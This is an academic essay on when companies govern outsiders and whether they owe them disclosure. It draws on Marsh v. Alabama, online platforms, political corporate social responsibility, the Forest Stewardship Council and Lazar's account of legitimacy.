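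Teachout (2018), in *The Problem of Monopolies & Corporate Public Corruption*, offers a narrower test than public effects. She argues that corporations exercise public power through monopoly control of a market or through campaign contributions and support for politicians, and that they then have the same responsibilities as anyone else with public power. But campaign contributions give a company power over the state, and a law it lobbied for is still the state's law. Monopoly is more relevant to Omar's problem but describes only part of it.

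### A narrower test

Anderson's definition of private government, Berle's test and the court cases discussed below suggest five signs that a company governs outsiders:

1. It makes rules about how they may behave.
2. It decides whether they have broken the rules.
3. It imposes the penalties.
4. They would lose a lot by leaving.
5. It does a job that people normally leave to the state.

A restaurant that bans phone calls and asks noisy diners to leave shows the first three signs. It governs its diners in the same broad sense that an abbot governs a monastery, but this government is trivial because diners can eat elsewhere.

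A water company that charges too much is the opposite case. Its customers cannot leave, but it hardly tells them how to behave beyond requiring them to pay their bills. It has what Bennett and Claassen (2022), in *The Corporate Power Trilemma*, call market power, meaning the freedom to set prices and other terms unchecked by competition. A regulator can deal with that by capping the price, but a cap would not help Omar, who needs to see the photograph and have somebody else review the decision.

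A company therefore governs when it makes rules, judges violations and punishes them, and its government matters more the harder it is to leave. This is a matter of degree, so the test shares some of the vagueness that Ciepley complained about. It is still much narrower than a test of public effects, because it excludes the singer and the investor however many people they affect.

The fifth sign is less reliable because countries differ on whether the state runs railways and hospitals, and because a private ambulance crew does public work without ruling anybody. But people can rarely manage without roads, police or courts, so a company that takes over one of these services is likely to have power over people who cannot easily leave.

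*The Complex Dualisms of Corporations and Democracy* gives a reason to doubt that outsiders need any of this protection. They can avoid a corporation's decisions by refusing to deal with it, and where that is unrealistic, elected governments can step in. The first point is right, and the fourth sign allows for it. Elected governments could help Omar, but Dale can go on banning him until a legislature acts. Relying on governments also assumes that companies do not have too much influence over legislators, and the same article suggests limiting that influence.

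### The company town

Chickasaw, near Mobile, Alabama, had houses, streets, sewers and a block of shops like any other small town, but the Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of it. During the Second World War, a Jehovah's Witness named Grace Marsh stood on the pavement near the post office and offered people religious literature. She learned she needed the company's permission and would not get it. The company paid a deputy sheriff to police the town, and when Marsh refused to leave, he arrested her. An Alabama court convicted her of trespass.

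In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Supreme Court overturned Marsh's conviction. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the more an owner opens property to the public for his own advantage, the more the public's rights limit what he may do with it. He added that people in company towns are citizens like everyone else and need uncensored information to make political decisions.

The company showed all five signs in its treatment of the people who lived in Chickasaw. Residents who disliked its rules could escape them only by giving up their homes and perhaps their jobs. Marsh could leave more easily, since there was a public highway thirty feet from the shops. The residents had the stronger complaint, because a company that decides who may speak in the streets controls what residents can hear, even if it punishes only visitors.

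Lawyers have read *Marsh* in two ways. On one reading, the Constitution bound the company because running a town is a public function. Berle suggested that the function was public only because one corporation owned the entire town. His reading, unlike the first, could also apply to the chain store. In 1948 New York's highest court had to decide whether *Marsh* gave a Jehovah's Witness the right to enter the corridors of a large apartment house owned by an insurance company. The court held that it did not, because running corridors, unlike running streets, was not a public function. Berle thought that was a reasonable place to draw the line.

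He also noticed a gap in the law. Gulf Shipbuilding had relied on Alabama's police and courts to punish Marsh, so the state was involved in any case. Most companies can enforce their rules without police or courts by refusing to serve someone, as Dale did with Omar.

### Nevada's plan for company governments

Gulf Shipbuilding governed Chickasaw because it owned the town. In 2021 Nevada's governor, Steve Sisolak, proposed letting technology companies set up local governments under state law. According to *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a company would have qualified by buying at least 78 square miles of land and investing $1 billion. It could then have imposed taxes and formed school districts and courts. The idea came from Jeffrey Berns, a cryptocurrency millionaire, and Sisolak hoped it would revive the state's economy. The proposal met immediate opposition,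 and Sisolak soon backed down.

These "Innovation Zones" would have shown all five signs by design. A resident who disputed a tax bill might have had to argue against the company in a court the company had formed. Supporters could reply that the zones would be new settlements, so everyone living there would have chosen to move in. This is a fair argument about the first residents in the first year, but it weakens as they buy houses, their children grow up there and the company changes the rules they agreed to.

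The zones would clearly have governed people, and because they would have used powers that Nevada had delegated to them, courts would probably have applied the Constitution to them. Residents would then have had freedom of speech on the sidewalks, as in Chickasaw after 1946. But constitutional rights would not have determined who chose the people in charge.

Ordinary elections may not settle it either. In May 2025, residents around SpaceX's launch site in Texas voted by 212 to 6 to become a city called Starbase. Most of the voters worked for SpaceX or had relatives who did. Atal and colleagues cite promotional documents for the project, according to which the town would appoint its own environmental regulators. Starbase is legally a public body with elected officials, but a resident who works for SpaceX and rents from it has a lot to lose by campaigning against the company's preferred candidate.

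### Online platforms

The legal scholar Kate Klonick interviewed people who had written and applied the speech rules at large platforms, and called these companies "the new governors" in a 2018 article of that name. In Facebook's early years, a small staff had a short list of things to delete and a general instruction to remove whatever made them feel bad. As the site grew and spread to more countries, the company replaced this with long, detailed rules. By the time Klonick wrote, thousands of moderators, many of them contractors, were applying the rules. More experienced staff supervised them and took harder cases. Lawyers and policy staff at headquarters decided the hardest cases and revised the rules.

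This system shows the first three signs, since Facebook writes rules for its users, judges their posts and suspends people. AI firms enforce usage policies in a similar way. Facebook's users have very little say in the rules. The company once let them vote on changes, but the result was binding only if 30% of all users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Turnout was far below the roughly 300 million required, and Facebook adopted the changes.

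A single company can govern some of its customers in a serious sense and others hardly at all, because some lose much more by leaving. Suppose Lucia sells handmade lamps to 40,000 followers on a platform where her brother watches football clips. He can find clips elsewhere, but she cannot take her followers with her. A mistaken suspension would be a small injustice to him but could close her business.

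Platforms mostly lack the fifth sign, doing the state's work. States did not run anything like Facebook before it existed, and a liberal state is not supposed to delete lawful posts for being rude. Klonick considered several comparisons that American lawyers make, including to company towns, broadcasters and newspaper editors, and found that none fitted platforms well. If a company had to do the state's work to count as governing outsiders, platforms would not qualify, even though their rules affect Lucia's livelihood more directly than most laws do.

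The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks the traditional picture of rules and penalties also misses some of this power. *Governing the Algorithmic City* describes companies whose software comes between people and shapes how they deal with one another. A platform decides which buyers see Lucia's lamps and which strangers can send her messages. It can also prevent an action outright, so that there is no offence to judge or penalty to appeal against.

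Lazar is right that this is power and that it needs a justification. But if every ranking counts as governing, the overbreadth objection applies again, because newspaper editors and bookshop owners also decide what people see. The narrower test still covers some rankings. If the platform moves Lucia down its search results because she posted late or linked to a rival site, it has punished her under a rule, whether or not it tells her so. A platform that moves her down because buyers have started to prefer glass lamps is acting more like a shopkeeper rearranging a shelf.

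### What American courts require

American courts have not followed Berle. In 1974 the Supreme Court heard the case of Catherine Jackson, a Pennsylvania woman whose electricity company had cut her off for not paying. She argued that she should have had proper notice and a hearing first. The company had a state charter, a licence and at least a partial monopoly, so it came close to meeting both of Berle's conditions. The Court held that these features did not make the disconnection an act of the state, because supplying electricity was not a power traditionally reserved exclusively to the state.

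After the financial crisis, *Finding State Action When Corporations Govern* (2009) argued that corporations had long been taking on government-like roles without the accountability that the law attaches to acts of the state. The Supreme Court has since confirmed that it will hold few private bodies to that standard. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a private nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run the public access television channels in Manhattan. The nonprofit suspended DeeDee Halleck and Jesus Papoleto Melendez after they made a film criticising it. They sued for violation of their freedom of speech and lost by five votes to four.

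Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that a private body can count as a state actor if it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, if the government compels it to take a particular action, or if the government acts jointly with it. Very few functions meet the first test. Running elections and running a company town do, but hosting other people's speech does not. The dissenters thought the nonprofit had taken the city's place when it agreed to run the channels.

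The state action doctrine determines whom the Constitution binds, not who governs. A judge may think that Facebook governs its users and still refuse to call it a state actor, because Facebook would then have to leave up a great deal of abusive but lawful speech. The legal test also depends on what governments did in the past, since it covers only functions that traditionally and exclusively belonged to the state. No government ever ranked the posts of a billion people, so a company that does this isn't performing a traditional state function, however much power it gains.

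The history of racial discrimination shows why the legal answer cannot settle the moral one. In 1883 the Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment did not apply to innkeepers and theatre owners who turned Black customers away, but their conduct was still wrong. In 1964 Congress used its power over interstate commerce to ban racial discrimination in hotels, restaurants and petrol stations. The ban addressed much of what had worried Berle without making any oil company a state actor.

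### The corporate power trilemma

A legislature that wants to do something about a powerful company has more than one option. Bennett and Claassen describe three pure strategies, each of which sacrifices one valuable goal:

- **Accept powerful firms.** This sacrifices the balance of power between a firm's shareholders and everyone else.
- **Make firms compete,** if necessary by breaking them up. This sacrifices economies of scale, the savings that come from operating on a large scale.
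- **Make firms accountable** to the people they affect. This raises agency costs, the costs of having some people act on behalf of others.

If the government leaves Dale alone, Dale can use its huge warehouses to keep costs down, and its board answers to shareholders who mostly want the same thing as each other. But Dale keeps its power over Omar. If the government splits Dale into ten rival chains, Omar may be able to shop elsewhere, but the smaller warehouses may cost more to run. If it gives cashiers, shoppers and townspeople seats on Dale's board, Dale can keep its warehouses and Omar gains some influence. But the board will spend more time on disagreements and find it harder to agree on whether the managers are doing well.

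Firms may also find ways to avoid accountability. Bennett and Claassen give the example of John Lewis, a British retailer whose employees are all co-owners with generous benefits. Its cleaners get none of these because outside contractors employ them. John Lewis adopted its egalitarian principles voluntarily, so other firms would probably try even harder to avoid principles that the law imposed on them.

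Governments can combine the strategies, and the best combination depends partly on why someone cares about the balance of power. People who want only to maximise total welfare will accept some imbalance if it makes goods cheap enough. Those who also care about how wealth is distributed will accept less, since shareholders tend to be richer than customers and workers. People who object to unequal power in itself will give up the most efficiency to reduce it.

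Bennett and Claassen consider several ways out of the trilemma and find that each only softens it. Shareholders might let managers refrain from exploiting a firm's power, but it is hard to believe that all of them would, and Omar would still depend on their goodwill. New technology might make small firms as efficient as large ones, but in the taxi and hotel trades it helped small providers while concentrating power in platforms such as Uber and Airbnb. Removing tariffs can expose a dominant firm to foreign competitors without breaking it up, but only where tariffs were protecting it. Better-designed accountability would be less burdensome, though giving more people a say will almost always impose some burden.

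Bennett and Claassen leave ordinary regulation, such as safety rules, outside the trilemma and ask what to do about the power that remains. This matters for Omar, because a law that entitled him to see the evidence and appeal to someone independent would not require a customer on Dale's board. The law would cost Dale money, and Bennett and Claassen acknowledge that the costs of monitoring and enforcing rules resemble agency costs. But it would leave Dale's warehouses and board as they are.

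A regulator could also make it easier for Lucia to leave the platform. Telephone companies have to connect calls to one another's customers, so people can change provider without losing touch with friends. If platforms had to exchange posts and messages in the same way, Lucia could move to a rival and still reach her 40,000 followers. Users would keep much of the benefit of a large network without depending on a single company. However, the platforms would have to agree on what to do with a post that one allowed and another banned.

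## Political corporate social responsibility

A company can have power over customers because they have nowhere else to shop. It can also do a government's work because no government is doing it. Some companies run clinics and schools where the state has built none, and some write rules for forests or factories that legislatures have failed to write. According to the theory of political corporate social responsibility (political CSR), companies that take on such public tasks become political actors and must answer to public deliberation.

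### A clinic and a pesticide rule

Suppose Dale buys its green beans from a poor district abroad, where the state has no clinic and nobody checks what farms spray on their crops. If Dale gave £50,000 to a hospital charity, that would be philanthropy. If it handed out mosquito nets because healthy pickers harvest more beans and shoppers like to hear about it, that would be ordinary corporate social responsibility (CSR), which companies usually justify by its contribution to long-term profit. If it pressed the agriculture minister to cut the export tax on beans, that would be lobbying.

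Dale goes further if it opens a clinic to everyone in the district and agrees with other supermarkets, the growers and a union on which pesticides the farms may use. It then makes decisions that people normally expect from a health ministry or parliament.

Scherer, Rasche and colleagues (2016), in *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, define political CSR as responsible business activity that turns companies into political actors, either by taking part in public deliberation and collective decisions or by providing public goods where the authorities are "unable or unwilling" to do so. In the strict economic sense, a public good is something like clean air, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and which nobody can stop others from enjoying. A clinic doesn't meet that standard because a doctor can see only one patient at a time, but the definition of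 political CSR also covers services that a society has chosen to open to everyone. Dale may also hope to profit from its clinic, as long as profit is not its only motive.

The theory dates from the 2000s and was developed mainly with multinational companies in mind. No binding international law covers everything these companies do across borders. They can play governments off against one another by threatening to produce elsewhere, and they often work in war zones or under governments that are too weak or too repressive to protect people. Friedman's advice to pursue profit within the law assumes that adequate laws exist.

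### Administering citizens' rights

In 2005 the management scholars Dirk Matten and Andrew Crane proposed a new meaning for "corporate citizenship", a phrase that companies had mostly used for their charitable work. They argued that some companies help administer the rights of citizens when a state cannot or will not. They meant social rights such as health care and education, civil rights such as free speech and property, and political rights such as voting.

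Dale's clinic provides a social right. If the police ask Dale which bean pickers joined a protest and it refuses to name them, it helps protect a civil right. Dale's role in political rights is less direct. People who have failed to get their government to ban a pesticide may boycott Dale until it stops buying beans sprayed with that pesticide, using the company as a channel for a political aim.

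A company that administers rights does not necessarily do it well, since Dale could also give the police the names. Palazzo and Scherer (2006), in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*, point out that Matten and Crane meant to describe what companies were doing and did not work out the moral implications. It is also doubtful that Dale gives anyone a right at all. Suppose Teresa, who picks beans, takes her son to the clinic and finds it closed. If the state had promised her health care by law, she could complain to an official or a court. She has no such claim on Dale, so the care she received was closer to a long-running gift.

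### Legitimacy through public argument

Palazzo and Scherer try to supply the missing moral standard by borrowing the sociologist Mark Suchman's distinction between three reasons why people accept an organisation. The growers may accept Dale because it pays them, which gives it pragmatic legitimacy. Shoppers may never have wondered whether supermarkets should exist, which gives it cognitive legitimacy. Dale has moral legitimacy only if people consider the arguments for and against what it does and conclude that its conduct is right.

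Palazzo and Scherer argue that companies used to manage well enough with the first two kinds of legitimacy. Most of them worked within one country, obeyed its laws and followed customs that nearly everyone shared. A multinational faces many sets of customs, which often conflict, and people question practices they once took for granted. For example, American companies had been moving their legal homes to offshore tax havens without much public objection, but after the attacks of September 2001 many Americans began to call this unpatriotic. Palazzo and Scherer conclude that companies increasingly need moral legitimacy, which they cannot gain through advertising.

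Political corporate social responsibility draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a law is legitimate only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and open discussion. Offering the union a school in return for silence about pesticides would be bargaining, whereas Dale would be deliberating if it showed the union its test results, listened to the pickers describe their headaches and was prepared to change its mind. The outcome has moral legitimacy because of how the participants reached it, so a good result that Dale imposed would not be enough.

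Read strictly, that standard is impossible to meet, because nobody could gather every picker, grower and shopper for an unhurried talk as equals. For this reason, Scherer and Palazzo (2007), in *Toward a Political Conception of Corporate Responsibility*, criticise some earlier philosophical work on CSR as utopian. They also reject research that treats responsibility as a way to make money, because it cannot explain what companies ought to do. Their own approach relies on Habermas's later theory of democracy, which Scherer (2012) calls "Habermas2" in a lecture to distinguish it from the earlier, more idealised "Habermas1". In the later theory, actual public debate is untidy and unequal, but associations, campaigners and newspapers take up people's problems and press decision-makers to address them. A company meets the standard by staying open to that pressure and answering it with reasons.

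Palazzo and Scherer accept that companies need profits and that markets should keep coordinating most of the economy, so Dale would not have to hold a debate about every delivery of beans. They want public debate to set the limits of profit-making where national law no longer does so reliably. In 2011 Scherer and Palazzo called this an extended model of governance, in which companies help to regulate the world economy. Scherer and colleagues later thought this definition too global, because a company can also fill a gap left by a town council.

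Palazzo and Scherer acknowledge several difficulties with deliberation. Clothing companies started to discuss conditions in their suppliers' sweatshops only after campaigners pressured them, so deliberation may depend on boycotts and marches, which are not themselves deliberative. Some opponents, such as campaigners against abortion or genetically modified food, cannot compromise without betraying their convictions. The media can also distort a debate, as Palazzo and Scherer think happened with the Brent Spar.

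In 1995, Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied it, and drivers in Germany boycotted Shell's petrol stations. Shell gave in and had the buoy taken apart on land. Greenpeace later apologised for greatly overestimating how much oil was on board. The case is awkward for the theory because Shell responded to a public outcry that rested partly on a false figure, and because Britain's elected government had approved the original plan.

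### The Forest Stewardship Council

At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments failed to agree on a binding treaty to protect forests. The following year, environmental groups, timber businesses and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for forestry and lets producers who meet them put its label on wood and paper. A forest owner who wants the label hires an independent certifier to inspect the forest. No law requires anyone to take part, but a sawmill may have little choice if its largest customers insist on labelled wood.

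According to the Forest Stewardship Council's *Governance*, a page on the organisation's own website, the FSC has more than 1,000 members. They belong to three chambers:

- the environmental chamber, for environmental groups;
- the social chamber, which includes indigenous peoples' organisations;
- the economic chamber, for those with a commercial interest in forests or forest products.

The General Assembly is the highest authority and normally meets every three years. Each chamber has a third of the votes, which it divides equally between members from richer countries (the "North") and poorer ones (the "South"). Within each half, organisations hold 90% of the votes and individuals 10%.

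The organisations in each of these six halves therefore share 15% of the total vote. Suppose 100 Northern companies belong to the economic chamber and 25 Southern organisations belong to the social chamber. Each company would have 0.15% of the vote, and each social organisation would have 0.6%, four times as much. If the companies persuaded another 100 firms to join, they would only halve the vote each company holds. This effectively guards against one weakness of open forums, where the side with the most money can send the most people.

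The Forest Stewardship Council's *Statutes* also regulate who can join. Two members must support each application. A business must describe its forest operations or sources of wood and name its directors, parent company and other relevant commercial relationships, though it may ask the board to keep financial information confidential. The board publishes applications at least every six months, and members can challenge any that it recommends. A challenge needs written evidence and the support of at least two members, and the General Assembly then decides it. Bodies owned or controlled by governments can join only under special conditions.

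The Forest Stewardship Council's (FSC) forestry standard requires the manager of a certified forest to publish a summary of the management plan free of charge. People affected by the forestry can request other relevant parts of the plan, except confidential information, for no more than the cost of copying. The certifier also publishes a summary of its inspection. If villagers downstream suspect that loggers are cutting too close to the river, they can compare the plan with the inspector's findings.

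By Palazzo and Scherer's standard, the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) does well on who takes part but less well on how they decide. Its *Protocol for the FSC General Assembly of Members* (2014) sets procedures for debating and voting on motions, but a vote can end an argument without changing anyone's mind. A motion passes only if all three chambers support it, so the companies can block any rule they dislike. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, a campaign group's account of the 2022 assembly in Bali, accuses the timber industry of organising to do this.

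Earthsight is particularly critical of one rule change that the assembly did approve. The FSC had normally refused to certify plantations on land cleared of natural forest after November 1994. In Bali, the members opened certification to companies that had cleared forest up to the end of 2020, provided they made up for some of the damage. An industry veto cannot explain that decision, because the motion also needed support from the environmental and social chambers. Some of their members may have believed that repairing damaged forests was worth the concession, or feared that the companies would leave.

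That fear would be reasonable, because companies can use a rival label, the PEFC, which began as an alliance of forest owners' national schemes and has often been less demanding. Enforcement has also been weak at times. In 2011 the body that supervises the FSC's certifiers had three managers for a programme with more than 22,000 certificates. That year the environmental group FERN gave up its FSC membership. Equal votes in the FSC thus cannot fully offset companies' ability to go elsewhere, which forest villages lack.

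### Nobody elected the company

Even a company with excellent intentions has a problem of authority. The people of the bean district did not choose Dale to run their clinic. They can't vote out the clinic's managers if they dislike its opening hours or treatments, and Dale may close the clinic if it finds cheaper beans elsewhere. The same complaint applies to companies that write rules about their own conduct, as AI firms do when they adopt voluntary safety standards.

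Companies sometimes withdraw from public tasks. Starting in 2021, members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to align their lending with climate targets. The largest American banks left around the end of 2024 amid criticism from Republican politicians, and the alliance closed in October 2025. A government can also abandon a climate policy, but its voters can punish it for doing so.

Scherer, Baumann and Schneider (2011), in *Corporate Citizenship and Corporate Governance*, distinguish companies that lobby, which gain more influence over the state than the principle of one person, one vote allows, from companies that do the state's work, which act without democratic authorisation or control. In a functioning democracy, the state can correct both problems. Where it cannot, Scherer and his colleagues propose making companies more democratic internally, for example by adding representatives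 of outside groups to boards and tying managers' incentives to public commitments.

Schneider and Scherer (2013), in *Corporate Governance in a Risk Society*, defend this remedy with the same residual-claimant argument that contract theorists use to justify shareholder control of the board. Those theorists argue that shareholders need control because contracts and laws protect everyone else. But in the bean district, nobody enforces Teresa's employment contract, no regulator stops pesticides from reaching her well, and Dale runs the only clinic. She therefore bears serious risks without protection, as shareholders do, but unlike them she cannot spread her risks across fifty companies.

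Schneider and Scherer use three grounds for accountability from the political scientist Robert Keohane to decide who deserves a voice. You may owe an account to those who authorised you, those who support you and those your actions affect. Shareholders qualify because they support the company with money. Teresa qualifies because Dale's actions affect her, although she has never dealt with Dale and works for a farm that sells to an exporter. Schneider and Scherer also draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people who take part in a structure that produces injustice share responsibility for changing it, even if they are not to blame for it.

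This risks including almost everyone, which was Ciepley's complaint about treating every effect on the public as a form of government. Schneider and Scherer narrow the group to people who bear risks that no government regulates. That would include Teresa but not a shopper in a country with good food safety laws. Cases such as climate change would still be hard, because Dale's lorries add slightly to a risk that everybody bears.

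They want these people to have influence at board level, because boards make the most important decisions, such as whether to invest in a country with a bad human rights record. Laws or voluntary international standards could require this. Many multinationals already have stakeholder panels, groups of outsiders who meet managers and comment on their plans. These panels are a modest start, since a company that chooses the members can leave out its fiercest critics and ignore what the other members say.

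Theory is also well ahead of practice. Ferraro (2019) observed in *Going Political* that the theory had stayed within debates about CSR, while companies still organised their boards on the idea that managers are the shareholders' agents. Kroll (2023), in *Corporate power and democracy*, reviews research that presents more democratic companies as an alternative to either restricting corporate power or accepting it. Kroll writes that extensive regulation seems unlikely in the near future. But a board that will not accept outside rules is also unlikely to invite Teresa to a meeting.

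### Whether companies belong at the table

In *Accountable to Whom*, Moriarty and Hussain (2018) argue that Palazzo and Scherer have given companies the wrong role. They distinguish "functionaries", who have to account for what they do, from "supervising authorities", who can hold others to account. In a town, for example, the head of the highways department is a functionary and the elected councillors supervise her. She can explain why a bridge costs so much, but only the councillors decide whether her explanation is good enough.

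Palazzo and Scherer invite companies into the discussion as fellow participants who can judge other people's arguments and help make the rules. Moriarty and Hussain object that this does not reduce the democratic deficit. If Dale has a say in what counts as an acceptable pesticide, it is partly supervising itself and also supervising Teresa. Moriarty and Hussain would exclude companies from policymaking in political CSR and admit only campaign groups and other bodies that meet their standards for a "politically representative organization."

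In the FSC, this would mean that the economic chamber loses its third of the votes, and the industry loses its veto. Forestry companies could presumably still explain what a rule would cost them. But the FSC cannot compel companies to take part. A timber company with no vote might prefer the PEFC, and a strict standard won't protect forests if no company adopts it. The campaign groups' mandate is also open to question, so much depends on the standards they would have to meet.

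Moriarty and Hussain are right in principle that a company's vote on the rules that bind it needs a justification. Expertise is not one, because experts can advise without voting. The real contribution of Dale or a timber company is its cooperation, which others need because no state can force it to comply. That may be a good reason to give it a vote for now, but the vote is a concession to the company's bargaining power, and the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) should not present it as democratic representation.

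Sabadoz and Singer (2017), in *Talk Ain't Cheap*, doubt that companies can deliberate properly even when they want to. They use Starbucks as an example because they thought it was genuinely committed. In March 2015, after protests over police killings of Black Americans, Starbucks encouraged its baristas to write "Race Together" on customers' cups and talk with them about race. Many people mocked the campaign, and the baristas stopped writing on cups within about a week.

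The conversations went badly because neither the barista nor the customer was free to speak as an equal for as long as the subject needed. The barista was on shift, in uniform, and following a suggestion from the company that could dismiss her. The customer wanted coffee, and there was a queue behind him. Sabadoz and Singer argue that the problem extends beyond one clumsy campaign and that for-profit firms are predictably hostile places for deliberation. Habermas himself had described markets as places where money coordinates what people do, so they do not have to persuade one another. A manager who concedes a good point about pesticides may lose sales to a rival who does not.

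They think political CSR needs significant changes but is not hopeless. One possible source of those changes is the idea of a deliberative system, in which the parts of a debate can be one-sided as long as the whole is reasonable. For instance, a barrister argues only for her client, but a trial can still reach a fair verdict because the other side replies and a jury decides. If companies are more like barristers than jurors, critics would no longer need to ask whether Dale is sincere, but they would need to ask whether its opponents have the money and information to reply, and who gets to decide.

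### Excusing weak states

Another objection is that political CSR worsens the problem it describes. Palazzo and Scherer cite Robert Reich, a former American labour secretary, who warned in 1998 that companies which take over the state's responsibilities may weaken the political system. Once Dale runs a clinic, the government can spend its health budget elsewhere, and residents who want a second doctor will petition Dale instead of their member of parliament. Dale may also cite the clinic when arguing for lower taxes, which would leave the government less able to build its own.

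The theory's defenders reply that companies are already political and that refusing to acknowledge this will not restore the state's role. Palazzo and Scherer call this politicisation unavoidable in a global economy without a world government. Teresa's son needs a doctor now, and her government may not supply one for twenty years. This is a good reason for Dale to open the clinic, but Dale should still help make a company clinic unnecessary by paying its taxes in full and planning to hand the clinic over.

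The defence is weaker when a government is unwilling rather than unable to act. A dictator may neglect bean pickers because he does not care about them, but an elected parliament may have weighed the pesticide's risks and allowed it to keep food cheap. If supermarkets then ban it, foreign buyers have in effect overruled the voters. Companies may also have caused the unwillingness themselves by threatening to leave if the rules became stricter. Scherer and colleagues describe how companies can push governments into such a race to the bottom, yet under their definition the same companies can count as political actors when they fill the gap.

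Relying on Habermas for political CSR is somewhat ironic. *Corporate Responsibility and Political Philosophy*, which defends a version of political CSR, counts him among the philosophers who denied that corporations are genuine moral and political agents. In a 2012 passage reproduced in *Habermasian Political Corporate Social Responsibility*, the management scholar Glen Whelan argued that a truly Habermasian theory would keep or rebuild the traditional division of labour between companies and states, in which companies would mainly have to do no harm.

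Wickert and van Witteloostuijn, in *Taking the P in political corporate social responsibility seriously*, discuss a study that bears on this dispute. It found that a country's "deliberative capacity", meaning how well its political institutions let different groups meet and voice their opinions, helps explain how prominent CSR is there. If companies behave most responsibly where public debate already works, they are supplementing good institutions more than replacing missing ones, and we should least expect the theory to work in the bean district.

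Governments may eventually regulate an industry that already has private rules, as happened with timber. In 2023 the European Union passed a law against selling timber and several other products from land deforested after 2020, though it later postponed the law's start. Importers can use an FSC certificate to help assess the risk, but they must still make their own checks. The law came thirty years after the FSC was founded. The label may have helped bring it about by showing that companies could trace their wood, or it may have delayed it by reassuring shoppers.

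### What a company would have to publish

A company that claims legitimacy through public deliberation has to disclose the evidence behind its arguments, because people cannot test them without it. Before Dale and the other supermarkets settle their pesticide rule, they would have to publish the residue tests, what is known about the pickers' health, the cost of safer chemicals and the reasons for the rule they prefer. The pickers would need this in their own language and early enough to reply. Afterwards, Dale would have to report the objections it received and explain why it accepted or rejected them.

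Dale should publish who may use the clinic, who sets its policies, how long its funding will last and how much notice Dale will give before closing it. Teresa could then press her government for a replacement before the clinic closes. Dale would also have to disclose what it asks of ministers. If it supports a strict pesticide rule in public and lobbies against one in private, people who hear only its public argument will misjudge both the argument and the company.

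Some secrecy is compatible with this. Patients' records should stay private, and a grower's recipe for a natural pesticide may be a legitimate trade secret as long as an independent laboratory can check that the pesticide is safe. People also change their minds more easily in closed meetings, where they do not lose face. Dale and the union could therefore talk privately, provided that they later publish what they agreed and why, and that the agreement binds nobody else until the public has had a chance to object.

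If Sabadoz and Singer are right that companies cannot be relied on to deliberate sincerely, independent checks matter more than the reasons companies give. A test of Teresa's well by a laboratory that Dale does not control would then be much more useful to her than a report on Dale's values. Such checks can also help companies. A trusted early measurement of the oil on the Brent Spar would have helped Shell.

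## From governing power to a duty to disclose

Few people would dispute that somebody should test Teresa's well. It is harder to say why Dale owes her the results, or why it owes Omar the photograph behind his ban. Theories of corporate power explain where the power comes from and whom it can harm. Someone could accept any of them and still think that a company owes people good decisions but no explanations. Getting from power to disclosure takes a further argument:

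1. A body governs a group of people.
2. Such power is legitimate only if those people, or others acting for them, can judge, contest and control how the body uses it.
3. They cannot do so without information.
4. The body therefore owes them that information.

The theories disagree mainly about the first premise, since each has its own account of whom a company governs and why. The argument covers only the disclosure a company owes because it governs people. A company can also owe information to people it does not govern. For example, a toymaker has to warn parents about lead paint because the paint could poison a child.

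### Why a good decision is not enough

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defends most of this argument. Lazar asks what people use their power for, how they use it, and whether they have a right to it. A wise dictator might do well on the first count and badly on the other two. Lazar holds that those who govern should keep to the rule of law and face removal if they fail, and that their right to govern comes from democratic authorisation by the people they govern. His "publicity requirement" adds that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to tell whether those in power meet these standards.

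Suppose a town appoints 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of it. One of them orders you to pick up a wrapper you did not drop. She may be a constable, but neither of you can show it. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give her authority. If he is right, openness is part of what gives someone authority, as well as a way to catch those who abuse it.

One objection is that results matter more. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand, so perhaps Omar should care only whether Dale's cameras are accurate. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because researchers can test a drug in trials, doctors mostly want what their patients want, and patients have good reason to trust them. But when a judge detains a defendant because software predicts that he will reoffend, nobody can find out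 what he would have done if released.

Dale's cameras fall in between. Dale can measure how often they confuse two faces, but it loses little by banning one innocent shopper, so customers can't assume that its interests match theirs. If a trustworthy outsider tested the cameras, Dale might have much less to explain, but it would have to disclose the results.

Nobody elected Dale, so perfect openness might only confirm that it lacks the authorisation Lazar requires. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) likewise distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, arguing that the principles a company publishes for its AI model remain the company's own judgement, however thoughtful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a similar point about fair procedures, which can make a company's rule less arbitrary but cannot authorise it. Disclosure is therefore at most a necessary condition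 of legitimate power, but it is still worth having. Legitimacy comes in degrees, as Lazar accepts, and people need to know how a company rules them before they can decide whether to authorise, restrict or replace it.

### People who can leave

Competition may protect people from a company's power without giving them any control over it. For example, a diner who dislikes a restaurant's ban on phone calls can eat somewhere else. This is a good objection to the second premise, which should instead say that power is legitimate only if people can control it or easily leave.

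Lazar doubts that people's ability to leave, or their agreement to a company's terms, justifies its power as much as companies hope. Consent carries little weight when people have no reasonable alternative. One person's consent can also harm others. If Lucia's brother lets a platform read his address book, the platform learns about friends who never signed up.

People also need information to decide whether to go elsewhere. A diner needs to see the menu, the prices and perhaps a hygiene rating before he sits down, but he has no claim to the minutes of the meeting where the owners banned phone calls. When leaving is easy, a company only has to disclose what people need in order to choose, but people who can't easily leave need to know enough to argue with its decisions.

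### Leaving it to the legislature

Another objection is that although the public should know how Dale uses its power, Dale shouldn't be the one to tell them. Parliament makes the laws that Dale obeys, and voters choose parliament. On this view, parliament should find out what it needs to know about Dale and tell voters what it has done in response.

This objection has some merit. Parliament can weigh the public's interest in the cameras against Dale's interest in keeping thieves from learning how they work, and Dale cannot be trusted to weigh the two fairly. But parliament cannot pass on what it doesn't know, so Dale would still have a duty to disclose, though to parliament rather than to the public.

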